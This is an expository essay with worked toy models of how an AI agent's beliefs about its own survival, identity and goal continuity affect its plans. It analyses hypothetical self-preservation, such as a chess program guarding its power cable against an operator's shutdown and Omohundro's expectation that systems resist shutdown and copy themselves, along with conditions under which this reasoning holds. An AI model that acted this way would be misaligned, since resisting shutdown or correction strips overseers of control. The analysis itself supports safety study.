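# How an artificial agent's beliefs about its own persistence shape its plans

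## Goal-directed programs and three beliefs about persistence

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Under the broadest definitions, a thermostat is an agent, as is a program that plays chess or steers a delivery drone. Some agents only react to their current surroundings. Others, called goal-directed programs, plan by predicting what each available action would lead to and then taking the one whose predicted results best meet their goal.

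An agent that plans ahead must predict, among other things, its own future. Suppose a chess program can spend today either winning easy games or studying for a tournament next week. Studying is useful only if something is there next week to use what the program learned. The program's persistence beliefs are its assumptions about whether it will still be running then, whether the system at the board will count as the same program, and whether that system will still be playing to win at chess. Each of these beliefs can change what the program does today. Much of what researchers know about them comes from small formal models, in which one can change a single assumption, hold the rest fixed and work out the effect on the plan.

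### The planning loop

An agent is usually described as running in a loop. In *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of how programs learn to act from rewards, the agent keeps an internal state that summarises what it has observed so far. It chooses an action by applying a policy to that state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent can be in. The environment responds with a new observation. The agent predicts its next internal state from the old one and the action, corrects the prediction with the observation, and repeats the loop.

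A goal-directed program scores each candidate action before it acts. It predicts the probability of every outcome, multiplies each probability by the outcome's utility (a number that records how highly the goal ranks the outcome), and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives a minimal example, in which a program must decide whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. The program's stored probability of survival is 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it, so the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3 and the program gives the drug. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same program with the same goal would withhold it.

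A program with a good goal can therefore still act badly if its predictions are wrong. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a pizza delivery drone that sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

### Reward, value and the discount factor

Most tasks take many steps, so the program needs a way to score a whole course of events. It usually does this with rewards, which are numbers the agent receives at each step. Utility is more general. Levine defines it on a complete trajectory, the full sequence of states, observations and actions, and a sum of rewards is one example. The horizon is the number of future steps for which the agent counts reward, and it can be infinite.

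The value function gives the total future reward that the agent expects if it starts in state s and follows policy π:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

E is the probability-weighted average over all the futures the agent's model allows, and rₖ is the reward k steps from now. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by γ. With γ = 0.99, to use Murphy's numbers, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. Planning means searching for the policy with the highest V.

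The same formula covers the end of a run. Murphy represents the end as a state that leads only back to itself and gives zero reward, so every term after the agent enters that state is zero.

An agent's discount factor, γ, may already encode a belief about persistence. Murphy interprets it as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.95 then expects to last about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second. But a designer might also choose 0.95 to make the agent hurry, or to keep an infinite sum finite, without considering how long the program will run. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations, but the difference matters when an action can change the risk of stopping. A planner can weigh a safe action against a dangerous one only if its model includes a risk that varies with the action, and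 a fixed γ does not vary.

### Ends and means

An outcome has terminal value for an agent if the agent's goal ranks it highly for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps to bring about something else. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and picks up their car keys to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, they put the keys back. The keys and the desire for chocolate are unchanged, but driving to the supermarket would no longer satisfy that desire.

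In a program, the distinction is between reward and value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows why it matters with a three-state program. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to move to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 for every step spent in it. From the intermediate state it can go on to the goal state, which gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the start. The intermediate state has a low reward, but its value is high because the agent must pass through it to reach the goal state.

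Suppose M is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1 in 100 chance of success. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer notices that the intermediate state is useful and mistakenly gives it a reward of +1 instead of −1. A round trip would then earn 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state would earn 1 per step, so the program stays there. Under the true reward it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the prize is large enough and returning to it takes long enough. Their theorem covers only the three-state program, but they expect the problem in richer settings too.

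Continued running is an obvious candidate for the same confusion, since an agent usually has to be running to earn anything. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) sets out the two cases as a pair of objectives:

- Survival as an end: maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · aliveₜ ], where aliveₜ is 1 if the agent is running at step t and 0 if not.
- Survival as a means: maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · rₜ ], where staying alive matters only because rewards arrive along the way.

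Both kinds of agent may guard the same power cable, and that work starts from pairs of agents that behave the same outwardly. A tester could still tell them apart by giving them a suitable choice. Suppose plan X keeps the agent running for ten steps and earns nothing, while plan Y keeps it running for three steps and earns 5. With no discounting, the first objective, which counts steps running, scores X at 10 and Y at 3. The second, which counts earnings, scores X at 0 and Y at 5. However, such a choice may never arise in ordinary operation.

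Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that a designer can build an agent that places no final value on its own survival. He argues that such an agent would still have an instrumental reason to survive under a fairly wide range of conditions, because it could then help achieve its goal later. How wide that range is remains disputed, but there is no dispute that the instrumental value comes from the agent's beliefs. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* states that, for a fixed utility function, instrumental value depends strictly on beliefs of fact. A planner that believes its survival will do nothing for its goal therefore has no instrumental reason to survive.

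### What "belief" means

A belief here is a stored quantity or model that the planner reads when it scores plans. The 0.9 in the penicillin program is a belief, and so is the drone's map. Levine uses the word only for the agent's probabilities about the current hidden state of the world, and calls the rest, such as the rule for what actions lead to, the world-model. Here the word covers both. A stored item counts as a belief if changing it, and nothing else, changes any plan's score. A comment in the source code saying that the program will run forever is not a belief if the planner never reads it.

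A model's omissions can also encode beliefs. If the planner's list of possible states includes none in which the program is off, the model implicitly assigns shutdown a probability of zero.

None of this assumes consciousness. The penicillin program consists of four short definitions and a sum, yet it has beliefs and a goal in the required sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues, in discussing the risks of advanced AI, that continued operation can become instrumentally valuable for a system that is neither conscious nor hostile, depending on the system and its constraints. Words such as "expects" and "itself" are shorthand for parts of a calculation.

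Beliefs are harder to identify in large trained systems, because nobody can point to the line of code that holds them, but they can sometimes be inferred from behaviour. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. The experimenter gradually raises the variable's probability and notes when the agent switches treatments. If the experimenter knows the agent's utilities, the switching point reveals its implicit estimates of how well the treatments work. Levine also presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalises this method. It shows that, for almost all decision problems of a certain class, an approximate causal model of the environment can be recovered from the behaviour of an agent that responds well enough to a broad range of such interventions. The theorem does not establish whether the agent stores that model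 anywhere, and it requires the agent's utilities to be known. Without them, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. For example, a program that guards its power cable might place terminal value on running, or it might predict that it will have useful work to do tomorrow.

### Three beliefs in one word

Engineers use "persistence" in several senses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates six, including keeping the thread of a conversation, resuming an interrupted task, remembering past encounters and retaining permission to act after the original request is over. These describe what a system retains. A persistence belief is instead what the planner has stored about its own future, and it can be false. For example, a program may plan to use credentials tomorrow that its operator will revoke tonight.

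Three such beliefs are easy to run together:

1. **Running.** The present process will go on running.
2. **Identity.** Some future system will be the same agent.
3. **Goal.** The system that acts in the future will have the goal that the agent has now.

The three beliefs nearly always occur together in people, but they can occur separately in software. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the questions of whether an agent stays the same when its memory moves to new hardware and which of two copies is the original, and notes that such questions become practical once agents migrate and replicate. In this example, the chess program counts whichever system holds the record of its past games as itself. Some programs in the literature instead identify with the computer they run on. The chess program then learns, correctly, what its operator will do tonight.

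In one case, the operator leaves the process running but wipes the record and replaces the chess goal with a checkers goal. The program can believe that it will keep running without holding either of the other two beliefs. Under its own rule for what counts as the same agent, the program running tomorrow is a different agent.

The operator could also end the process, load the record onto another machine the next day and set that machine to play checkers. Only the identity belief would then be true, because the process and its goal would be gone, but under the rule the new system would still be the same agent.

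Finally, the operator might end the process, delete the record and install a newly written chess engine. The original program does not persist by either of the first two standards, but the new engine still plays chess, so only the belief about the goal is true.

Not everybody would accept the middle case. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, ties an AI agent's identity over time to continuity in the pursuit of goals, and on that view a system that has switched to checkers is a different agent. Bostrom similarly suggests that goal-continuity might be a key aspect of survival for software that freely swaps bodies and memories. This may well be the right definition for a court deciding whom to hold responsible. It is less useful for predicting what a planner does, because the planner acts on whatever rule it has stored, and a rule based on memory or hardware can give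 a different answer from one based on goals.

Which belief matters to the plan depends on what the program's utility function counts. Suppose that tomorrow's system wins ten games in each case, at whichever game it plays. Three versions of the program, which differ only in whose wins they count, would score the three nights like this:

| What the operator does tonight | Counts chess wins by any system | Counts all wins by this process | Counts all wins by the holder of the record |
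|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the process, wipes the record, sets checkers | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ends the process, moves the record, sets checkers | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ends the process, deletes the record, installs a new chess engine | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Real cases will seldom be this clear-cut, because a planner can use one belief as evidence for another. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) discusses a robot whose utility function rewards winning at chess. He treats unplugging the robot and changing its goal to include checkers as separate threats, and the robot would resist both. Copies and proxies that promote the same goal make the loss of any single machine less serious, but Omohundro expects copied systems to keep protecting themselves because each will be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of any other system's. On this account, the robot protects its own process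 because it doubts others' goals, so good evidence that its replacement will pursue the same wins just as well would remove this particular reason for staying switched on.

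## How expected survival changes a plan

An agent's belief about whether it will keep running is the easiest of the three persistence beliefs to study, because a planner can store it as a single number, the probability of surviving the next step. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2024) argued for giving legal rights to AI systems that show coherent, long-term agency, and suggested that such agency might take the form of a self-identity that stays intact over time. A reader asked how this fitted with Barnett's view that consciousness does not exist. Barnett replied that people plan for the future because they believe that they will personally suffer the consequences of acting rashly, and that this belief can shape their plans without a conscious self. He asked the reader to imagine a simple Python program that maximises a variable in its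 memory over the long term. The program identifies with the computer it runs on, and claims that its lasting identity explains why it cares about the variable.

### Printing a belief and planning with it

Barnett's description fits two quite different programs. Call the variable x, and suppose the program runs on two computers, each with its own x in memory. It identifies with one of them. It can add 3 to that computer's x at once, or it can start a job that adds 10 after five steps, provided the computer is still running by then. Here is a version that only prints its belief:

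```
me = "computer 1"
survival = {"computer 1": 0.9, "computer 2": 0.7}   # believed, per step
print("I am", me, "and my lasting identity is why I care about x")

now   = 3
later = 10
take whichever is larger
```

The planning version differs in one line:

```
later = 10 * survival[me]^5
```

With these settings, both versions wait for the 10. The printing version compares 10 with 3, and the planning version compares 5.90 with 3. If `me` is changed to "computer 2", the printing version prints a different sentence but still waits. The planning version scores the delayed job at 10 × 0.7⁵ = 1.68, so it takes the 3. Lowering computer 1's survival probability from 0.9 to 0.7 has the same effect.

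Barnett's claim holds for the planning version. A stored name and a stored probability are enough to make the program wait when waiting is worthwhile and act sooner when it isn't. The program's explanation of itself is less accurate. It "cares" about x because its last line compares amounts of x, which it would do whatever name `me` held. The identity belief determines which x counts and how long it is worth waiting.

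The printing version also looks prudent, since it always waits for the larger sum. It leaves survival out of the calculation, so it plans as if its computer were certain to last, whatever it prints. An agent can therefore behave prudently and talk of a lasting self without the talk guiding its behaviour. This limits what the thought experiment can establish about people, but Barnett needs only the weaker point that human planning is compatible with a purely functional belief.

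In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make the same distinction a formal requirement. They propose four tests for calling something inside a model a belief: it should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used, meaning that it guides what the model does. The sentence on the screen could pass the first three tests but would still fail the last.

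Even with a large model, outsiders can check whether its decisions vary with its stated beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. Some questions asked for a probability, such as the chance that a patient has kidney disease, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then inferred a single degree of belief per case from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. On those subjects, at least, strong models behave more like the planning version. None of the questions concerned a model's own survival, and what a model says about that might well be unrelated to its decisions.

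### A repair that costs one step

A program that can only wait or hurry takes its survival probability as given. A more interesting planner can change it. Suppose a program earns 1 at every step and believes that it survives each step with probability 0.9. Counting the present step, it expects to earn

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

In general, a program with hazard h expects 1/h. (These sums assume that nobody else earns for the goal once the program has stopped.)

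Now the program can repair its power supply. The repair takes one step, in which the program earns nothing, and raises the probability of surviving each later step to 0.95. At that probability, expected earnings are 1/0.05 = 20. The program must first survive the repair step at the old risk, so its expected earnings if it repairs are 0.9 × 20 = 18. This is more than the 10 expected without the repair, so the program makes the repair even though staying on is not part of its goal.

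This repair halves the hazard, from 0.1 to 0.05. For any other starting hazard h, halving it pays if

(1 − h) × 2/h > 1/h,

which simplifies to 2(1 − h) > 1, or h < 1/2. Above one half, the program is more likely than not to stop during the repair, and doubling what comes afterwards cannot make up for that.

| Believed survival per step | Expected earnings without repair | Expected earnings with repair | Choice |
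|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | repair |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | repair |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3 | repair |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | either |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.33 | keep earning |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.22 | keep earning |

By the same algebra, a one-step repair that removes a fraction f of the hazard h is worthwhile only if f is greater than h. At a hazard of 0.1, it has to remove more than a tenth of the risk. The program would spend up to six steps to halve that hazard, since 0.9⁶ × 20 = 10.6 is more than the 10 it can expect without a repair, but not seven, since 0.9⁷ × 20 = 9.6. Delaying a one-step repair that halves the hazard is worse than making it immediately, because earning for one more step first gives 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2 instead of 18.

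A program certain of its survival never repairs, because a repair would use up a step and prevent nothing. If it has N steps of work ahead and a hazard of zero, it earns N by working and N − 1 by repairing first.

A program that expects to stop soon does not repair either. The bottom rows of the table show this for a high hazard, and a deadline has a similar effect. Suppose the program still expects a 0.9 chance of surviving each step, but also expects its operator to switch it off after nine steps whatever happens. Working straight through earns an expected 6.13 and repairing first earns 6.06, so the program does not repair. With ten steps left, working straight through earns 6.51 and repairing first earns 6.66, so it repairs.

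So the agent wishes to repair only when the danger is between the two extremes. In this model, the wish appears abruptly at the safe end. Halving a hazard of h gains the agent 1/h − 2 steps' earnings, which is 998 steps' earnings for a hazard of 1 in 1,000, but if the hazard is exactly zero, the repair is a waste. The jump occurs because the horizon is endless, so even a rare failure eventually cuts short an unlimited run of earnings.

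### Believed and actual hazard

Everything in the table follows from what the program believes, but its actual earnings also depend on the machine. Suppose the power supply's actual hazard is 0.1. If the program's stored hazard is 0, it expects to run forever, skips the repair and earns 10 on average. If the stored hazard is 0.6, it expects to earn 1.67, but it also skips the repair and averages 10. If the stored hazard is 0.3, it expects to earn 4.67, makes the repair and averages 18. This last expectation is far too low, but the program still makes the best choice because its stored hazard and the actual hazard are both between 0 and the threshold of 0.5.

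An operator could therefore stop the repairs by overwriting a number, without touching the power supply. The program would then plan as though it were safe, although it would still fail as often as before.

A needless repair loses the program at most one step's earnings, but neglecting a useful one loses it 1/h − 2, where h is the actual hazard, and this loss grows without limit as h shrinks. If only the program's earnings matter, a designer who is unsure of the hazard should overstate a small one rather than set it to zero. The program can also be wrong about what the repair does. If it expects the repair to raise its chance of surviving each step to 0.95, but the repair changes nothing, the program will use a step on the repair and earn 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 10.

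### Adding a discount factor

So far a reward in the distant future has counted as much as a reward now, provided the program lives to collect it. Suppose the designer also wants the program to hurry and gives it a discount factor γ. A reward k steps away then shrinks twice: it arrives with probability pᵏ, where p is the survival probability, and it is worth γᵏ of its face value if it does arrive. The expected worth of a reward r is

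pᵏ × γᵏ × r = (pγ)ᵏ × r,

so the planner behaves as if it had one factor, p times γ. With p′ for the survival probability after repair, the two plans score

- keep earning: 1 / (1 − γp)
- repair first: γp / (1 − γp′)

With γ = 0.9 and the original numbers, repairing is still better than not repairing, by 5.59 to 5.26. With γ = 0.8, it is worse, by 3.00 to 3.57, even though the machine and the belief about survival are the same. Repairing gives up a full step's earnings now in return for higher expected earnings later, and a lower γ gives those later earnings less weight. The two options are equal at a γ of about 0.88.

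Discounting also smooths out the jump at zero hazard. With γ = 0.9, spending a step to halve the hazard is worthwhile only if the believed hazard is between about 0.04 and 0.29. Below that range, failure is too remote to justify the step, and above it, the program expects too short a future to make up for the step. The range narrows as γ falls and closes at γ = 7/8. Below that value, the program never spends a step on halving its hazard, whatever hazard it believes it faces.

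### One number or two

Murphy's reading of the discount factor as a chance that the run will end is exact as long as no action changes that chance. In *Death and Discounting*, Shwartz states it as an equivalence between a decision process with discounted costs and one that runs for a finite, random time. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) give the argument for learning agents in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. An agent's discounting by γ in a world without danger can be replaced with a 1 − γ chance of death at each step, which multiplies the probability of every move from one state to the next by γ. A reward t steps away then keeps its full worth, but the agent is γᵗ times as likely to reach it, so every policy has the same value as before from every state.

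An agent may discount a future reward because of a risk to the reward rather than to itself. In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) uses an "uncertain lifetime" to represent a broken promise or a vanished reward as well as death. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of an animal that stores food, which another animal may raid. Halevy also notes that an outside observer sees only the combined discounting and cannot tell how much of it comes from impatience and how much from doubt about collecting the reward.

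A repair breaks the equivalence, because it changes the hazard. Here are three programs with the same combined factor of 0.81, each offered a repair that halves whatever hazard it believes in:

| Believed survival | Discount factor | Without repair | With repair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 1 | 5.26 | 8.53 | repair |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.26 | 5.59 | repair |
| 1 | 0.81 | 5.26 | 4.26 | keep earning |

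A repair removes danger but leaves impatience as it was, so the planner has to know how much of the 0.81 is danger.

A survival probability can also be false, and evidence can correct it, whereas facts about the power supply have no bearing on a discount factor that only expresses how much the designer wants the program to hurry. Such a discount factor can still make an agent behave as if it expected a risk it has never met. Fedus and colleagues point out that a designer can prepare an agent for a dangerous world by training it with discounting in a safe simulator, since the policy that scores best under the discount is also the best one under the matching hazard.

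### When the hazard is unknown

A constant discount factor corresponds to a hazard that the program is sure of, but most programs would have reason to be less sure. Suppose a program has just moved to an unfamiliar machine whose hazard is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. Averaging the two possibilities, its chance of surviving one step is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, and its chance of surviving two is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Its chance of surviving the second step if it survives the first is therefore 82 per cent. For the third step, the corresponding figure is 89 per cent. The chance rises with each step because the longer the program survives, the more likely it is that the machine has the lower hazard, and no single discount factor can reproduce this rise.

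Shwartz reaches a related result by starting with a sum of several discounted costs, each with its own discount factor. He finds that such a sum generally models a process about which the agent has only partial information, rather than the process with several time scales that designers might hope to model.

The uncertainty also affects the decision to repair. The average hazard of the unfamiliar machine is 0.5, and a program sure of that figure would be indifferent to halving it. The uncertain program expects (10 + 1.11)/2 = 5.56 if it keeps earning and (18 + 0.22)/2 = 9.11 if it repairs. It repairs because the possibility of long survival on the safe machine outweighs the small loss on the dangerous one.

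Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this kind of averaging to explain why people in experiments do not discount future rewards at a constant rate, as they do in economists' standard model. Fedus and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a stranger who offers a million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but if the same two sums were offered in 365 and 366 days, many would wait the extra day. A hyperbolic curve fits such choices. It gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number.

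The derivation is short. In continuous time, a hazard rate λ gives a probability e^(−λt) of surviving to time t, so λ corresponds to a discount factor of e^(−λ) and to a hazard of 1 − e^(−λ) per step. Suppose the agent does not know λ and spreads its belief over all positive values according to an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k). Low rates are then the most probable, and high ones are possible. Averaging the survival probability over this belief gives

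s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt).

The hyperbola is an average of exponential curves. Other beliefs about the hazard rate give other curves. For example, if the agent considers every rate between 0 and some maximum m equally likely, survival to time t has probability (1 − e^(−mt))/(mt). The table compares three agents that have the same average hazard rate, 0.1, and differ only in how sure they are of it.

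| Time ahead | Sure of 0.1 | Equally likely from 0 to 0.2 | Exponential with mean 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.050 | 0.091 |

The three agents give almost the same weight to a reward one step ahead. At a hundred steps, the agent with the exponential belief gives a reward about 2,000 times as much weight as the confident agent does. Uncertainty about the hazard makes an agent more patient about the far future, even though its average estimate of the hazard is no lower.

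Uncertainty about the hazard rate can also make a program's expected earnings infinite. A program that earns 1 per step and is certain that the hazard rate is 0.1 expects to earn about 10 in total. If its belief is instead an exponential distribution over hazard rates with the same mean, its expected total grows without limit, because its probability of surviving to time t, 1/(1 + 0.1t), shrinks too slowly for the sum to converge. The distribution gives a little weight to rates extremely close to zero, at which the program would survive for an enormously long time. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only tasks whose totals stay finite. A designer could also avoid it by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate.

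The stranger's offer works the same way for a program. With k = 0.1, an immediate reward of 10 beats 10.5 one step later, which is worth only 10.5/1.1 = 9.55. When both rewards are 20 steps further away, the 10 is worth 10/3 = 3.33 and the 10.5 is worth 10.5/3.1 = 3.39, so the program plans to wait. If it applies the same curve afresh at step 20, it will take the 10 after all, and its earlier plan will have failed to predict its behaviour. Halevy proves that an agent keeps to its plan if it updates its belief on having survived and is otherwise impatient at a constant rate.

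The forecast hazard rate can fall even when the true rate rises with wear or age. Halevy makes this point about people, whose risk of death rises with age after childhood. He models each person's hazard rate as an unknown personal frailty multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with age. If the belief about frailty follows an exponential distribution, the forecast rate falls whenever this factor's growth rate is lower than the expected initial hazard rate. For example, if a machine has an expected initial rate of 0.1 per step and wears at 5 per cent a step, its forecast rate falls from 0.1 towards 0.05 as it keeps running, while its actual rate rises.

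### Hazard beliefs in learning agents

Most learning agents avoid these integrals by estimating the value of a state as the reward just received plus γ times their estimate for the next state. This shortcut requires a constant γ, which a hyperbolic curve does not have. But a hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential curves, so Fedus and colleagues have their agent learn many value estimates in parallel, each with its own γ, and combine them using weights that follow from the belief about the hazard.

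The method was tested in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent's only choice is which path to follow. Path 1 is 1 step long and ends in a reward of 1, path 2 is 4 steps long and ends in a reward of 2, path 3 is 9 steps long and ends in a reward of 3, and so on. Training involves no danger, so the belief about danger exists only in the discount curve. In the test, the agent may die on the way, at a hidden hazard rate that the environment draws at the start of each episode from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05.

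When the agent's belief about the hazard matched the actual distribution, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single discount factor. Fedus and colleagues then gave the agent false beliefs. When it believed the mean hazard was 0.1, twice the actual mean, the error was 0.493, and when it believed the mean was half the actual one, the error was 0.814. These moderately wrong beliefs still gave smaller errors than most single discount factors, but only the overestimate beat the best one.

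Errors in value matter to a plan only if they change the choice. The formula 1/(1 + kt) shows when they do. The value of path i is i/(1 + k·i²), so the choice and its results can be worked out for each belief:

| Believed mean hazard rate | Path chosen | Reward the agent expects | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 6 | 3.16 | 2.14 |
| 0.05 (correct) | 4 or 5 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.58 | 2.07 |
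| 0.2 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.67 |

The agent that underestimates the danger chooses a path that is too long and dies more often than it expected. The agents that overestimate the danger settle for less reward than they could have had, though on average they do better than they expected. Misjudging the danger by a factor of two reduces the reward here by less than a tenth of the best possible reward.

An agent can be wrong about the shape of the hazard distribution as well as its mean. When the actual hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.235. The hyperbolic agent lost most of its advantage over an ordinary agent with a constant γ = 0.975, which had an error of 0.266. Poorly chosen constants still gave much larger errors, such as 4.029 for γ = 0.99.

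The benefit of the hyperbolic belief is harder to find outside Pathworld. On 14 of 19 Atari games, an agent that acted on hyperbolic values beat Rainbow, a strong existing agent. But a variant that learned the same value estimates and acted on an ordinary exponential one did about equally well. The improvement seems to have come from training on several time horizons at once, which helped the agent learn the games, and had little to do with its beliefs about survival. This agrees with Fedus and colleagues' view that hyperbolic discounting should help when the hazard is uncertain and the agent must choose between a small reward nearby and a larger one further off.

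## When survival is useful for a goal and when it is not

The program in the last section repaired its power supply only because it expected to earn more if it kept running. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, almost any goal would give a capable agent this kind of reason to keep running.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless explicitly counteracted. His opening example was a chess-playing robot. Nobody programs it to protect itself, but he expected it to resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources because it pursues a goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the case for self-protection to one conditional: if a robot aims to play good chess, and plays none when it is off, then it should try to stay on.

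Bostrom turned the argument into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things, such as survival, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

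### The beliefs behind the argument

The conditional about chess leaves several beliefs unstated. To see them, suppose an action costs the agent c and raises its chance of running tomorrow from s to s′. Let G(on) be how much of the goal will come about tomorrow if the agent is running, and G(off) how much if it is not. The action is worthwhile if

(s′ − s) × (G(on) − G(off)) > c.

Suppose the chess program can spend time tonight guarding its power cable. It would miss 2 wins, but its chance of running tomorrow would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If it runs tomorrow, it will win 10 games, and if it doesn't, nobody will play. Guarding the cable therefore adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 expected wins tomorrow and loses 2 tonight. The table changes one belief at a time and keeps the goal the same.

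| What the program believes | Rise in survival chance | Wins if on | Wins if off | Expected gain | Guards the cable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| The operator has already decided, cable or no cable | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | no |
| The chess club is closed tomorrow | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| A replacement would win 8 games | 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | no |
| The operator will set the program to play checkers | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

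So the argument applies only if the agent believes that its actions affect its survival, that its running affects the goal, that nobody else would do the work equally well, and that it will still have the goal. The replacement case is the only one in the table where the decision depends on how much the program gives up by guarding the cable. If guarding it meant giving up half a win, the program would still do so, because it would gain 0.8 of a win. In the other three cases, it would not guard the cable if that meant giving up any fraction of a win.

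Some goals make the second belief false from early on. A program that only has to launch a probe on the right course has nothing left to do once the probe is on its way. If running would make the outcome worse by the goal's standard, G(on) is lower than G(off), so the agent has a reason to stop.

### A successor that does part of the work

The third belief comes in degrees, and the repair example shows what degree of it makes the repair worthwhile. In the earlier sums, nobody earned anything for the goal after the program stopped. Suppose instead that a successor takes over at the first step on which the program no longer runs, and that it earns q per step for ever, compared with the program's 1. As before, the discount factor γ is 0.9, the chance p of surviving each step is 0.9, and a one-step repair raises that chance to p′ = 0.95 for later steps.

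At a step t ahead, the program is running with probability pᵗ and earns 1. Otherwise the successor earns q. The expected earnings are

pᵗ × 1 + (1 − pᵗ) × q = q + (1 − q)pᵗ.

The goal therefore receives q at every step whoever is working, and the program's survival adds only the remaining 1 − q. Adding up the discounted steps gives

- keep earning: q/(1 − γ) + (1 − q)/(1 − γp) = 10q + 5.26(1 − q)
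- repair first: γq/(1 − γ) + (1 − q)γp/(1 − γp′) = 9q + 5.59(1 − q)

The 10q becomes 9q because nobody earns during the repair: the program is busy, and the successor has not started. The repair is worthwhile when 0.323(1 − q) > q, which means

q < 0.323 / 1.323 ≈ 0.24.

This program does not repair its power supply if a successor will do at least a quarter of the work. With a successor that works at half speed, repairing the power supply scores 7.29 and carrying on without the repair scores 7.63.

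The threshold is this low because the repair was barely worth making in the first place. If g is the gain from repairing when there is no successor, the same steps give a threshold of g/(1 + g), and g depends heavily on how patient the program is:

| Discount factor | Gain from repair with no successor | Program repairs while q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 1.87 | 0.65 |
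| 0.99 | 5.80 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.89 |

With no discounting, the successor's endless work makes both totals infinite, but their difference is still finite. A patient program stops repairing itself only if it expects a very good replacement. No program in the table repairs itself if it expects a successor as good as itself.

A low q can also represent doubt about the successor's goal, as Omohundro expected copies to have about one another. If the program expects a successor to work at full speed but gives it only a 50 per cent chance of sharing the goal, q is 0.5. A q of 0.5 is high enough to prevent the repair at a discount factor of 0.9, but not at 0.99.

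Delay in starting the successor has a similar effect, since each step of delay multiplies q by γ. At γ = 0.9, the repair is still pointless if an equally good successor starts 13 steps late, but at 14 steps the effective q is 0.23 and the program makes the repair.

If the successor is better than the program, the program's survival can hinder the goal. Suppose the program can switch itself off by spending one step in which neither it nor the successor earns anything. Waiting a step before doing so earns 1 now, but loses q at the next step if the program would still have been running then. That loss is worth γp × q, so the program should switch itself off at once if q exceeds 1/(0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.23.

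### Goals in the world and goals in memory

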